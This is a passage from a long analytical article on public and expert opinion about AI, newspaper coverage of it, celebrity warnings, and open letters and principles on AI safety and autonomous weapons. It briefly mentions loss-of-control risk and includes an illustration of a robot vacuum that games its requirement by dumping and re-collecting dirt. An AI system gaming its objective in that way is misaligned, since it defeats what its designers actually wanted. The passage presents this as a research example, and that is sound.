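The public trusted the US military much more than American AI researchers did. On a scale from 0 to 3, the public's average rating was 1.56, compared with 0.73 among researchers in the 2019 survey. The public trusted scientific associations less than the researchers did, with an average of 1.35 compared with more than 2. The questions differed slightly, but not by enough to explain gaps this large.

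People who trusted the institutions in charge of genetically modified food and nanotechnology were more willing to accept those technologies. But Zhang and Dafoe found that trust in companies, governments or international bodies did not predict support for developing AI once they allowed for age, income and similar characteristics. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. One possible explanation is that people in 2018 had not yet connected AI with the organisations building it.

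### Human-level machines

Zhang and Dafoe defined HLMI as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person at each task. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of existing by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When the answers were combined in the same way as in the 2016 survey of researchers, they gave HLMI an even chance of existing by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers. The researchers' definition was stricter, but that probably explains only part of the 35-year gap.

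The 54% median comes from how the analysts treated missing answers. Respondents chose between ranges such as 40–60%, and the analysts gave each range a single value, such as 50% or 70%. None of these values was 54%. But 13% of respondents answered "I don't know", and the analysts gave them all the average of everyone else's answers, which was 54%. The median fell within this group. Among those who gave an estimate, the median was 50%.

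Toby Walsh, whose survey of AI and robotics specialists also produced dates in the 2060s, asked readers of a news article about AI the same question. Their median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2039. The general public thus expected it well before specialists did. With 2026 nearly over, machines still cannot do most physical jobs, so the American forecast was too early. But AI researchers' forecasts have since moved closer to the public's, reaching 2042 by December 2024.

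Of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents, 31% supported developing high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 27% opposed it. When asked about its long-run effect on humanity, 5% chose extremely good, 21% good, 21% neutral, 22% bad and 12% "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", while 18% did not know. Overall, Americans favoured AI as they knew it, but were roughly evenly divided about building HLMI and slightly pessimistic about its long-run effect.

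The researchers surveyed in 2016 were more hopeful than the public. The worst outcome was chosen by 12% of the public and given an average probability of 9% by the researchers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* puts both groups on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), with the public at −0.17 and the researchers at 0.08.

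The researchers' score looks like a mistake. They gave an average of 27% to the best outcome and 9% to the worst, and these two alone contribute

$$2(0.27) - 2(0.09) = 0.36$$

The total would be as low as 0.08 only if the researchers thought a bad outcome much more likely than a good one. But their median answers were 25% for a good outcome and 10% for a bad one, so the real gap between researchers and the public was probably wider than the published one.

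In this survey, only 25% of American women supported developing HLMI, compared with 39% of men. Men may well have written most of the books about the danger of advanced AI, but this result is at odds with some writers' claim that mainly men feared it. Those writers had attributed the fear either to evolution or to the fact that privileged men did not suffer from more immediate harms such as biased software.

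### Differences between countries

Most early surveys covered only North America and Europe. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), Kelley, Yang and colleagues, mostly at Google, surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. In all eight countries, most people expected AI to have a large effect on society, and support for developing it responsibly was strong. Worry was more common in the richer Western countries, while excitement was more common in Brazil, India and Nigeria. The surveys were online, so they left out many poorer and rural people in India and Nigeria, whose opinions might have differed.

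The World Risk Poll of 2019 also reached people without internet access. Gallup interviewed more than 150,000 people in 142 countries for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, and asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020) of Oxford University analysed the answers. The share expecting mostly harm was 49% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 47% in North America, 43% in Europe, 25% in Southeast Asia and 11% in East Asia. In China, 9% expected mostly harm and 59% mostly help.

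Latin America's result means wealth cannot explain the whole pattern. People in China may also have been reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promoted heavily, but that would hardly explain the low figures in Japan or South Korea.

The European figure seems to contradict the 2017 Eurobarometer, in which 61% had a positive view of robots and AI. Wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Gallup's interviewers described AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions, which encourages people to imagine something independent of human control. The Eurobarometer described robots and AI as helpers in daily life.

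### Polls since 2020 and what they can be compared with

Old and new polls are hard to compare because pollsters often changed the question. From 1983 to 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked Americans whether "computers and factory automation" would create more jobs than they eliminated. Zhang and Dafoe asked the same about "automation and AI" in 2018, and 27% agreed while 49% disagreed. Agreement had fallen by 12 percentage points since 2003, and the share who did not know had risen by 18. But the earlier surveys were by telephone and this one was online, where people may find it easier to admit that they do not know. Disagreement had hardly changed, so there is no good evidence that Americans had become more worried about jobs.

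European polls have the same problem. The share with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in late 2014, a decline Robohub reported in *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015). Only these two figures can be fairly compared, because the later ones also cover AI. The 61% in 2017 was for robots and AI together, and the latest figure, 62% in Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), was for robots and AI in the workplace.

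Between 2017 and the 2025 report, the share of Europeans who thought the latest digital technologies were good for the economy fell from 75% to 62%, and the share who thought they were good for society fell from 64% to 56%. The Commission itself compares these results, but the comparison needs care because Eurobarometer's wording of the newer question adds "including Artificial Intelligence", and Britain had left the European Union in the meantime. Some of the fall could come from feelings about AI in particular. The share who wanted careful management was still 84%, close to the 88% of 2017. More than 70% also thought that robots and AI improve productivity, according to the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025).

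Pew has better evidence of a real change in the United States, because it has repeated much the same question to its own panel. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in late 2022, then rose to 52% by August 2023 and was 50% in 2025. ChatGPT came out just before the rise, and millions of people knowingly encountered AI for the first time through it. Earlier surveys had usually found that people who were more familiar with a technology approved of it more. For example, the European Commission's *Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life* (2017) reported that people who were better informed about new technologies, or used them more, had more positive opinions of them. This could have been because enthusiasts seek out new technology, and the American results since 2022 suggest that wider use of AI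 does not automatically make a population more favourable towards it.

Public knowledge of AI is still limited. In a British poll described in ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), only 31% felt confident they could explain how modern AI models work. Two-thirds expected AI to increase unemployment, and more educated people were more likely to expect this. The difference by education could reflect the spread of language models into office work, but the question in the 2018 American survey was too different to show that educated people have changed their minds.

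The best recent comparison of public and expert opinion is also Pew's. In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based experts the same questions. It found the experts through AI conference programmes and published the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Opinion | US public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
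| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| The government will regulate AI too little | 58% | 56% |
| Would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

Zhang and Dafoe asked whether people supported developing AI, while Pew asked what effect they expected it to have, so the first row does not show that support among Americans fell from 41% in 2018 to 17%. The comparison between the two columns is sounder. The experts were far more optimistic than the public about what AI would do, but just as likely to expect too little regulation.

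Pew's experts do not represent everyone who works on AI, since nobody has a complete list to sample from. They also disagreed among themselves, with 63% of the men expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Because most of the experts were men, a group with more women would have been closer to the public's 17%, though still well above it.

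## How newspapers reported AI and whom they quoted

Several teams studied press coverage of AI using content analysis, which means coding texts by fixed rules to count themes or tone. Most found that coverage was favourable or evenly balanced, although people in AI often blamed journalists for the public's fears and accused them of illustrating every story with the killer robot from *The Terminator*.

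### Thirty years of the New York Times

The longest detailed record covers one newspaper, the New York Times. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) collected every article it published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all. They used software to keep only the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left a little over 8,000. They chose paragraphs because whole articles would have taken too long to annotate and single sentences often refer to AI only as "it".

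Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, read each paragraph for 15 cents a time. They rated on five-point scales how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was. They also ticked which of eight hopes and seven concerns it expressed, such as better healthcare, lost jobs or loss of control. Fast and Horvitz dropped paragraphs with an average relevance of 3 or less and grouped the rest by article. An article counted as optimistic if its average optimism rating was above 3 and as pessimistic if it was below 3. It counted as expressing a concern if at least one of its paragraphs did.

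AI's share of the newspaper's articles was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from the 1980s. Worries about jobs and about machines without ethics also became more common, as did hopes for healthcare. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988.

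The ratio of optimism to pessimism is less reliable than it looks. Annotators agreed about 70% of the time on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic. If that figure refers to pairs of annotators, two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed nearly 60% of the time. Averaging three ratings removes some of this noise, but many paragraphs must have been hard to classify. A cheerful report of a new robot also counted as optimism, even if the reporter made no claim about how robots would affect society.

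There is even less evidence on loss of control. The annotators found only 231 mentions in 30 years, an average of fewer than eight a year. Both the number of AI articles and the share mentioning loss of control rose, so most of the mentions must be recent and the 1980s baseline comes from only a handful of articles.

One annotator's vote was also enough to give a paragraph a label. Fast and Horvitz tested this rule for one concern, military uses of AI, by checking every paragraph that at least one annotator had marked. They found that 81% of the labels were right. Requiring two votes eliminated the wrong labels but also excluded 41% of the paragraphs that did express the concern. Loss of control is a vaguer idea than military uses, so its labels may contain more mistakes. A constant error rate would not by itself produce a rising trend, but annotators who had just read about Elon Musk's fears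 might have noticed the idea more readily in an article from 2015 than in one from 1987.

Fast and Horvitz looked for the same trend on Reddit. They trained a simple program on the annotated paragraphs to recognise mentions of loss of control from the words used, then ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Mentions of loss of control rose in much the same way, so the recent rise is unlikely to have been a quirk of one newspaper's editors. However, the two sources are not independent, because Reddit users spend much of their time discussing news stories.

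### Other newspapers and the charge of negative bias

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, sampled 399 articles that mentioned AI, published in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. They sampled in proportion to the number of such articles each newspaper published each year. Most of the sample came from The New York Times, which had published far more of these articles than the other four newspapers combined. Three trained graduate students coded whole articles.

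The study reported benefits in 211 articles and risks in 190, though its breakdown by topic gives slightly different totals of 195 and 188. In that breakdown, 96 articles mentioned only benefits and 89 only risks, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Main topic | Articles | Only benefits | Only risks | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and economy | 143 | 51 | 15 | 31 | 46 |
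| Science and technology | 96 | 24 | 23 | 29 | 20 |
| Politics and policy | 49 | 6 | 16 | 8 | 19 |
| Threats | 34 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 4 |
| Ethics | 25 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 4 |

This ratio is much more even than two or three to one, but the two results need not conflict. An enthusiastic article can mention a risk in passing, and Chuan and colleagues counted such an article under both headings. About five in six of their articles date from 2016 to 2018, mostly after Fast and Horvitz's data ended. Coverage was changing in those years, with ethics coming up in 8% of the articles from 2017 and 27% of those from 2018, the year of the Uber crash and the Cambridge Analytica story.

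How an article balanced benefits against risks depended heavily on its subject. Business reporters mostly wrote about benefits, while articles on ethics mostly described risks. Coverage of medical AI was the most positive. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* includes a count of 90 newspaper articles on AI in health, most of them British, of which 78 were hopeful and four were negative. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI* likewise found that coverage of diagnostic AI was far more positive than coverage of AI in general, and that very few articles discussed its ethical, legal or social implications. Readers of such articles would have learned little about problems like those Google's eye-screening software had in Thai clinics.

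The risks mentioned most often in Chuan and colleagues' sample were the technology's own shortcomings, job losses and privacy. Journalists described misuse and job losses more specifically than they described any benefit. They were vague about threats to human existence and runaway machines, perhaps unavoidably, since neither has happened.

Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested the complaint that journalists were hostile to AI. They called the belief that negative coverage, illustrated with pictures from the film, caused public concern "Terminator Syndrome", and argued that it discouraged scientists from talking to reporters. They ran Google's sentiment-analysis software on news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative. According to Medical Xpress (2020), most of it was positive.

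Sentiment software is a crude way to measure attitudes toward AI because it scores the emotional tone of words. Fast and Horvitz had avoided it because tone isn't the same as optimism about AI. A report that a program detects cancer early is good news, but it is full of unpleasant words. A mostly positive tone also doesn't show that frightening images were rare. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware thesis on three newspapers and a cable news network, found that most stories portrayed AI positively, yet one of the two most common frames presented it as "Pandora's box" or "Frankenstein's monster". Researchers who remembered seeing a lot of Terminator images may have remembered correctly, but they were wrong to conclude that the press was against them.

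### Industry's place in the news

The tone may have been favourable partly because articles often relied on business sources. Chuan and colleagues found that 65% of articles quoted or cited someone from a business, while 29% did so for a scientist and 24% for an expert outside the sciences.

British reporters depended on companies in a similar way. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), studied eight months of coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Most articles started from an industry concern, such as a new product. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry and 17% from universities. The researchers complained that journalists often repeated companies' self-interested claims and presented AI as a private commercial matter in which governments had little part. The researchers also found that right-leaning outlets wrote more about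 economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones wrote more about ethics and discrimination.

Even the academics in the news often had ties to companies. For *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), Brennen, Schulz and colleagues searched 114 major news outlets for the names of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States.

| | Britain | United States |
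|---|---|---|
| Share of news mentions going to the ten people mentioned most | 77% | 70% |
| Share of academic citations those ten people had | 9% | 8% |
| Share of news mentions going to the ten most-cited academics | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Academics with industry ties, out of 150 | 20 | 29 |
| Share of news mentions going to academics with industry ties | 57% | 72% |

More than half of these leading researchers never appeared in the news. In Britain, by simple division, an academic with industry ties got about eight times as many mentions as one without, and in the United States about eleven times as many. Brennen and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusted for factors such as field and length of career, put the ratios at 35 for Britain and 21 for the United States, but these estimates are very uncertain, so the simpler figures are a safer guide.

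Companies have large press offices that help to get their researchers noticed, but they also hire people who are already well known, so it is not clear whether the job or the prominence came first. A British journalist told Brennen and colleagues that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". Others said that reporters on a deadline go back to whoever gave a good quotation last time, and some admitted to taking quotations from other newspapers' articles. A person who has been in the news once is therefore likely to be in it again. Two of the 12 most-mentioned academics in the two countries were philosophers, not computer scientists.

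### The warnings of Hawking, Musk and Gates

The most famous warnings about AI came from people who had never worked on it professionally. In May 2014 the Independent, a British newspaper, published an article by Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, but named only Hawking in the headline. Prompted by the science-fiction film *Transcendence*, they wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

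Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Asked about AI at an aerospace symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October, he said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI, and that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". The Guardian left out the "probably" in its headline, "Elon Musk: Artificial intelligence is our biggest existential threat".

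On 2 December 2014, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". The interview was about new software that helped him speak by predicting his next word, and he had just said that the simple AI of the day was very useful. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates raised a similar concern on 28 January 2015 while answering questions from the public on Reddit. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought would be good if managed well, and superintelligence to become a concern a few decades later. He said he did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

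All three thus mentioned or assumed benefits as well as dangers. A reader who saw only the headlines would not have known it.

Musk and Mark Zuckerberg quarrelled publicly about AI in 2017. On 15 July, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before something went wrong. Eight days later, a viewer asked Zuckerberg about this during a live Facebook broadcast. Zuckerberg called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" irresponsible, and said AI would make cars safer and diagnosis better. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". Newspapers around the world reported the exchange, although neither man was an AI researcher and neither had offered much of an argument. Both also had money at stake, since Musk had helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and Facebook was spending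 heavily on AI.

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) used the term "expanding experts" for people like Hawking and Musk, whose undoubted expertise in one field gave them authority in another where their knowledge was questionable. He followed their statements through the press from 2014 to 2018 and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He argued that real AI experts were largely absent from the debate and that governments should bring them in.

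There is good evidence that the celebrities got people's attention. On Twitter between 2007 and 2018, people associated AI with existential risk more often than with any other risk. This association became popular only after the last quarter of 2014, when Musk spoke at MIT and Hawking spoke to the BBC, and no disaster had occurred to prompt it. Newspapers focused less on threats, which were the main topic of only 34 of the 399 articles in Chuan and colleagues' sample.

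The second half of Galanos's thesis, that AI experts were missing, is weaker. Russell helped write the first of Hawking's warnings. Five years earlier, the New York Times ran a front-page story on a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists discussed whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. Horvitz, who later counted such articles, was one of the organisers. AI researchers had therefore raised the subject in the press well before the celebrities did, though to a much smaller audience.

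Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that when he first took an interest in AI risk, around 2007, people told him to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. Once Gates, Hawking and Musk had voiced concern, he wrote, journalists objected that no real AI researcher agreed with them. He listed researchers who had raised the issue, including David McAllester, who had influenced the chess computer Deep Blue and thought self-improving machines would be "incredibly dangerous", and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, who found Russell's concerns reasonable.

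Alexander's list refutes the claim that only outsiders were worried, but some people on it weren't. A researcher could qualify by taking seriously either an extreme risk or a near-term "singularity", the point at which machines begin to improve themselves beyond human understanding. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the list, expected machines to replace people and looked forward to it. The surveys of researchers are also a much better measure of how common an opinion was.

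The sceptics whom journalists quoted against Musk also had commercial interests in AI. Andrew Ng worked for Baidu and Yann LeCun for Facebook, and Brennen and colleagues found that researchers with such industry ties often appeared in news coverage. Ng and LeCun knew far more about machine learning than Musk did, but a reporter who wanted a well-informed critic without a commercial interest would have had to look harder, and most apparently did not. Whether the warnings were right depends on the arguments, regardless of who made them.

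By 2026 Galanos's complaint no longer applied to the people giving the warnings. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September and said that AI could kill everyone, several former colleagues publicly supported him. According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI systems under control, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. The Anthropic researchers know the technology as well as anyone, but they also belong to the industry, so the second complaint, that most of the people quoted in the news come from companies, still applies.

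### Coverage after 2018

Two later studies looked beyond the New York Times. *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?* (Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, 2022) used software to sort articles from the New York Times and the Washington Post, published from 1985 to 2020, into topics by the words they share. AI and automation appeared mostly in articles about work, art and education. Chuan and colleagues had found that business was the most common topic, but the two studies used different lists of topics and covered mostly different years.

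Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023) describes a comparison of more than 7,500 articles from May 2019 to May 2021. The researchers classed the New York Times and the Washington Post as liberal-leaning, and the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post as conservative-leaning. Michael Allen of Virginia Tech reported that the liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI. If that was already true before 2016, Fast and Horvitz's choice of newspaper would have made American coverage look more pessimistic than it was.

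Studies of very recent coverage differ on its tone. *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence*, from 2024, rated 34 of 40 European news articles as positive or neutral. *The guarded engagement loop*, a 2026 paper on why people hold back from using AI, cites a much larger study of headlines around the world, in which most were neutral but negative ones outnumbered positive ones. Outlets in richer countries were negative more often, about 24% of the time, while outlets in poorer countries wrote more about innovation and less about ethics and privacy.

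The press may have turned against AI after ChatGPT. But headlines can't be compared directly with paragraphs, because editors often write gloomier headlines than the articles deserve, as Musk's "probably" shows. Nobody has published a comparable series for the years since 2016 using Fast and Horvitz's method, so the size of any change is unknown.

Newspapers still seem to depend on companies. A critique in Tech Policy Press argues that New York Times coverage still centres on commercial firms and the ongoing stories about them. The articles examined used the word "chatbot" 180 times, but mentioned "large language models" and "natural language processing", the technologies behind chatbots, fewer than 20 times.

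### What papers printed and what readers believed

In their paper on the "public perception" of AI, Fast and Horvitz used New York Times coverage as a stand-in for public opinion because no survey went back 30 years. It was a poor one. In 2017, after three decades of mostly optimistic coverage in the Times, most of the Americans in Pew's survey were worried about machines taking over jobs.

Most people may not have learned about AI from newspapers. Kelley and colleagues cite one poll in which 58% of respondents said they got information about it from films, television and social media, and another from 2016 in which only 19% had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator*. These figures give some support to those who blamed Hollywood, but they don't show whether the films made anyone more afraid.

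The press may have influenced which problems people thought about more than whether they liked AI. Zhang and Dafoe noted that the dangers Americans rated most likely in 2018 were ones that the news had covered heavily. But reporters cover a problem partly because it is common, which could also explain the match. Chuan and colleagues did not assume that coverage caused opinion. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, a study of American surveys from 2024 and 2025, found that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general. This was consistent with the media's growing attention to AI's dangers, but the researchers left it to future work to test whether one caused the other.

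Testing how news coverage affects readers requires an experiment that randomly assigns what they read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Such an experiment can isolate the effect of one headline on one day, but not the effect of reading a newspaper for years.

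## How open letters, principles and government reports weighed benefits against risks

Newspapers usually quoted one person at a time, and often only that person's most alarming remarks. Researchers who wanted a more careful position on record signed open letters, and companies and governments soon published their own principles and reports. Because people with opposed views had to accept the same wording, these texts are good evidence of what they could agree to say in public, but not of what any of them privately expected.

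### What "beneficial AI" let people sign

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, founded the year before to reduce catastrophic risks from technology, invited AI researchers, economists and lawyers to a private conference in Puerto Rico. According to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge University, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped to organise the conference and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for it. The open letter that followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is a few paragraphs long. Its signatories called AI's potential benefits "huge" and thought an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable". The letter does not use the words "risk" or "danger"; the closest phrase is "potential pitfalls", and it gives no example of one.

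More than 11,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Bostrom, Omohundro and Musk, but also Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who thought fears of superintelligence were confused. According to a Bloomberg report from that February, the physicist Max Tegmark circulated the letter to find common ground between people who saw superintelligence as a significant existential risk and people like Etzioni, who thought one-sided coverage was damaging the field.

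The word "beneficial" let people with different concerns sign the same letter, because it names a goal without specifying what might prevent people from reaching it. Bostrom could sign to prevent extinction, and Etzioni to show that his field was responsible. The word also made safety part of building good AI. If the aim is AI that does what people want, preventing it from doing something else is ordinary engineering and doesn't conflict with progress. The signatories therefore asked for research, and laboratories could sign without slowing down or giving up a product. Within days, Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

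This compromise had appeared before the letter, at the 2009 Asilomar meeting that Horvitz helped to organise. Most participants doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, but they still wanted more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. Neither the participants nor the signatories of the 2015 letter had to decide what should happen if AI improved faster than the research did.

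*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out the research that the letter called for. It was far more specific than the letter about harms, covering unemployment, inequality, privacy, autonomous weapons and loss of control. It also noted that the law can discourage beneficial technology. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, carmakers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths instead of receiving thanks for the lives saved.

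They divided the technical work into four parts. Verification means proving that a system meets its written requirements, while validity means making sure that those requirements describe what people actually want. Security is protection against deliberate manipulation, and control is people's ability to correct a system that is already running. The difference between verification and validity is the most useful part of the agenda. A verification theorem has the form

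$$\text{environment satisfies } \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \text{behaviour satisfies } \psi$$

where $\varphi$ stands for the designers' assumptions and $\psi$ for their requirements. A system with such a proof can still do harm if $\varphi$ is false. Nobody had proved anything about Uber's test car, but its engineers made a mistake of this kind when they did not allow for pedestrians outside crossings. Or $\psi$ may be the wrong requirement. A robot vacuum cleaner that must collect as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. No proof rules this out, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check $\psi$ against.

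For long-term research, Russell and colleagues needed an argument that would persuade people who doubted that superintelligence was coming. They compared it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down. Put as an inequality, research that costs $c$ is worthwhile if

$$p \, r \, L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of a disaster, $L$ is the loss it would cause, and $r$ is the share of the danger that the research would remove. Suppose that $p$ and $r$ are both 1% and that $L$ is one year of world output, about $75 trillion in 2015. The left side is then $7.5 billion, far more than anyone was spending.

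The weak point is $r$, because research may find nothing useful, whereas an insurer has to pay after a fire. If a small chance of an enormous loss justifies the research the signatories asked for, it might also justify slower development, which would cost more but could remove more of the danger. Russell and colleagues asked only for research and "vigorously" rejected the label "anti-AI" that some people had given their agenda.

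### Twenty-three principles and a 90% rule

Two years later the same institute sought agreement on more than research. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the method. Staff condensed opinions from existing reports on AI's opportunities and threats into a list of principles, and surveyed the people they had invited. In January 2017 more than 100 of them met at Asilomar and discussed the revised list in small groups, which sometimes produced several versions of one principle. Everyone then voted on every version, and the organisers kept only wording that at least 90% of participants supported, which left 23 principles.

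The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) include much that the 2015 letter left out. Separate principles call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", strictly controlling systems that improve themselves, and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. LeCun signed the principles, though he later wrote that machines have no drive to dominate.

The wording of the principles explains how 90% of the participants could agree to them. The principle on existential risks requires efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", so someone who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can accept it without having to act. Another principle states that advanced AI "could" represent a profound change in the history of life, which people can accept without believing that it will.

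Two computer scientists who signed the principles agreed with the one called Capability Caution, which advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, but they had very different priorities. Dan Weld of the University of Washington disliked that it seemed to imply superintelligence was coming soon. He was much more worried about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy compared the principle with cryptography, where designers plan for the worst case, and concluded that people should assume AI will become as capable as possible.

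Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the Asilomar conference, said the participants were setting standards for a field with "no cohesive identity", according to Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) objected that only two of the principles dealt with transparency, one about explaining harm after it happened and the other about explaining decisions in court. He thought the public also needed to know what advanced systems were for and how they worked, since many of their actions would be too subtle for people to notice.

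### Weapons, where researchers asked for a ban

Researchers published the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) on 28 July 2015 at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet set criteria. This definition excludes cruise missiles and drones whose targets a person chooses.

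Signatories to the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons acknowledged that replacing soldiers with machines could reduce the owner's casualties, but argued that this would also make it easier to start a war. Their main argument was that autonomous weapons would be cheap to mass-produce, unlike nuclear weapons, which need rare materials. They warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". An early count by the Future of Life Institute (2015) lists 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other signatories.

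AI researchers could more easily support restraint on weapons than in other areas, because the burden would fall mostly on armies and arms manufacturers. The letter also appealed to the researchers' own interests. Its signatories feared that if a few colleagues built weapons, a public backlash would reduce AI's later benefits.

The US government disagreed with the signatories about the remedy. In a report published the next year, its officials wrote that autonomy in weapons could mean fewer bombs and fewer dead civilians, and noted that nobody had defined "meaningful human control". A 2012 Defense Department directive does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but it requires senior officials to approve them before formal development and again before use. The signatories had cited the bans on chemical and biological weapons as precedents, but those bans are easier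 to check. An inspector can look for a nerve agent, but a remotely piloted drone may need only a software update to become autonomous.

More than eleven years later, there is still no treaty. In September 2026, ministers and United Nations officials at a forum in New York called on governments to start negotiating one that November. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used cheap drones that can steer themselves through the last part of an attack.

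Google employees had more success against their own company. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in April 2017, used machine learning to find people and vehicles in drone video. In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was supplying some of the software. Google said the software only marked images for a person to review and was not for offensive use. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

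A week later Pichai published principles for the company's work on AI. The first was "Be socially beneficial", but he also listed things Google would not build, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google thus gave up revenue, which no signatory of the 2015 research letter had to do. However, the military continued Project Maven with other contractors, so the protest limited Google's work but didn't stop the technology's development. In February 2025 Google removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis and another Google executive argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help support national security.

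### What governments and their advisers proposed

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) began in December 2014 and planned to publish regular reports for a century. Its founders listed loss of control of AI as a topic, and Russell and colleagues quoted them on it. The first report, published in September 2016, barely discussed the subject. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz and Stone (2018) explained that the panel concentrated on specialised systems because general intelligence was much further off. The panel's 17 members, including Etzioni and Rodney Brooks, described AI's effects on eight parts of city life, such as transport, healthcare and policing. They found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity.

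The panel also treated opposition to AI as a danger. In AI100's *Guidelines for the Future*, its members warned that misunderstanding and "scare-mongering" could turn people against technologies that might benefit everyone, which would be "a tragic mistake". They feared that strict rules would stifle innovation or drive it abroad, and cited a study of privacy law in five countries. It found that detailed rules in France and Spain had led companies to focus on avoiding fines, while broader legal duties in Germany and the United States had led them to hire privacy staff and consult outsiders. Those broader duties came with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, so the study supports flexible law but not voluntary principles.

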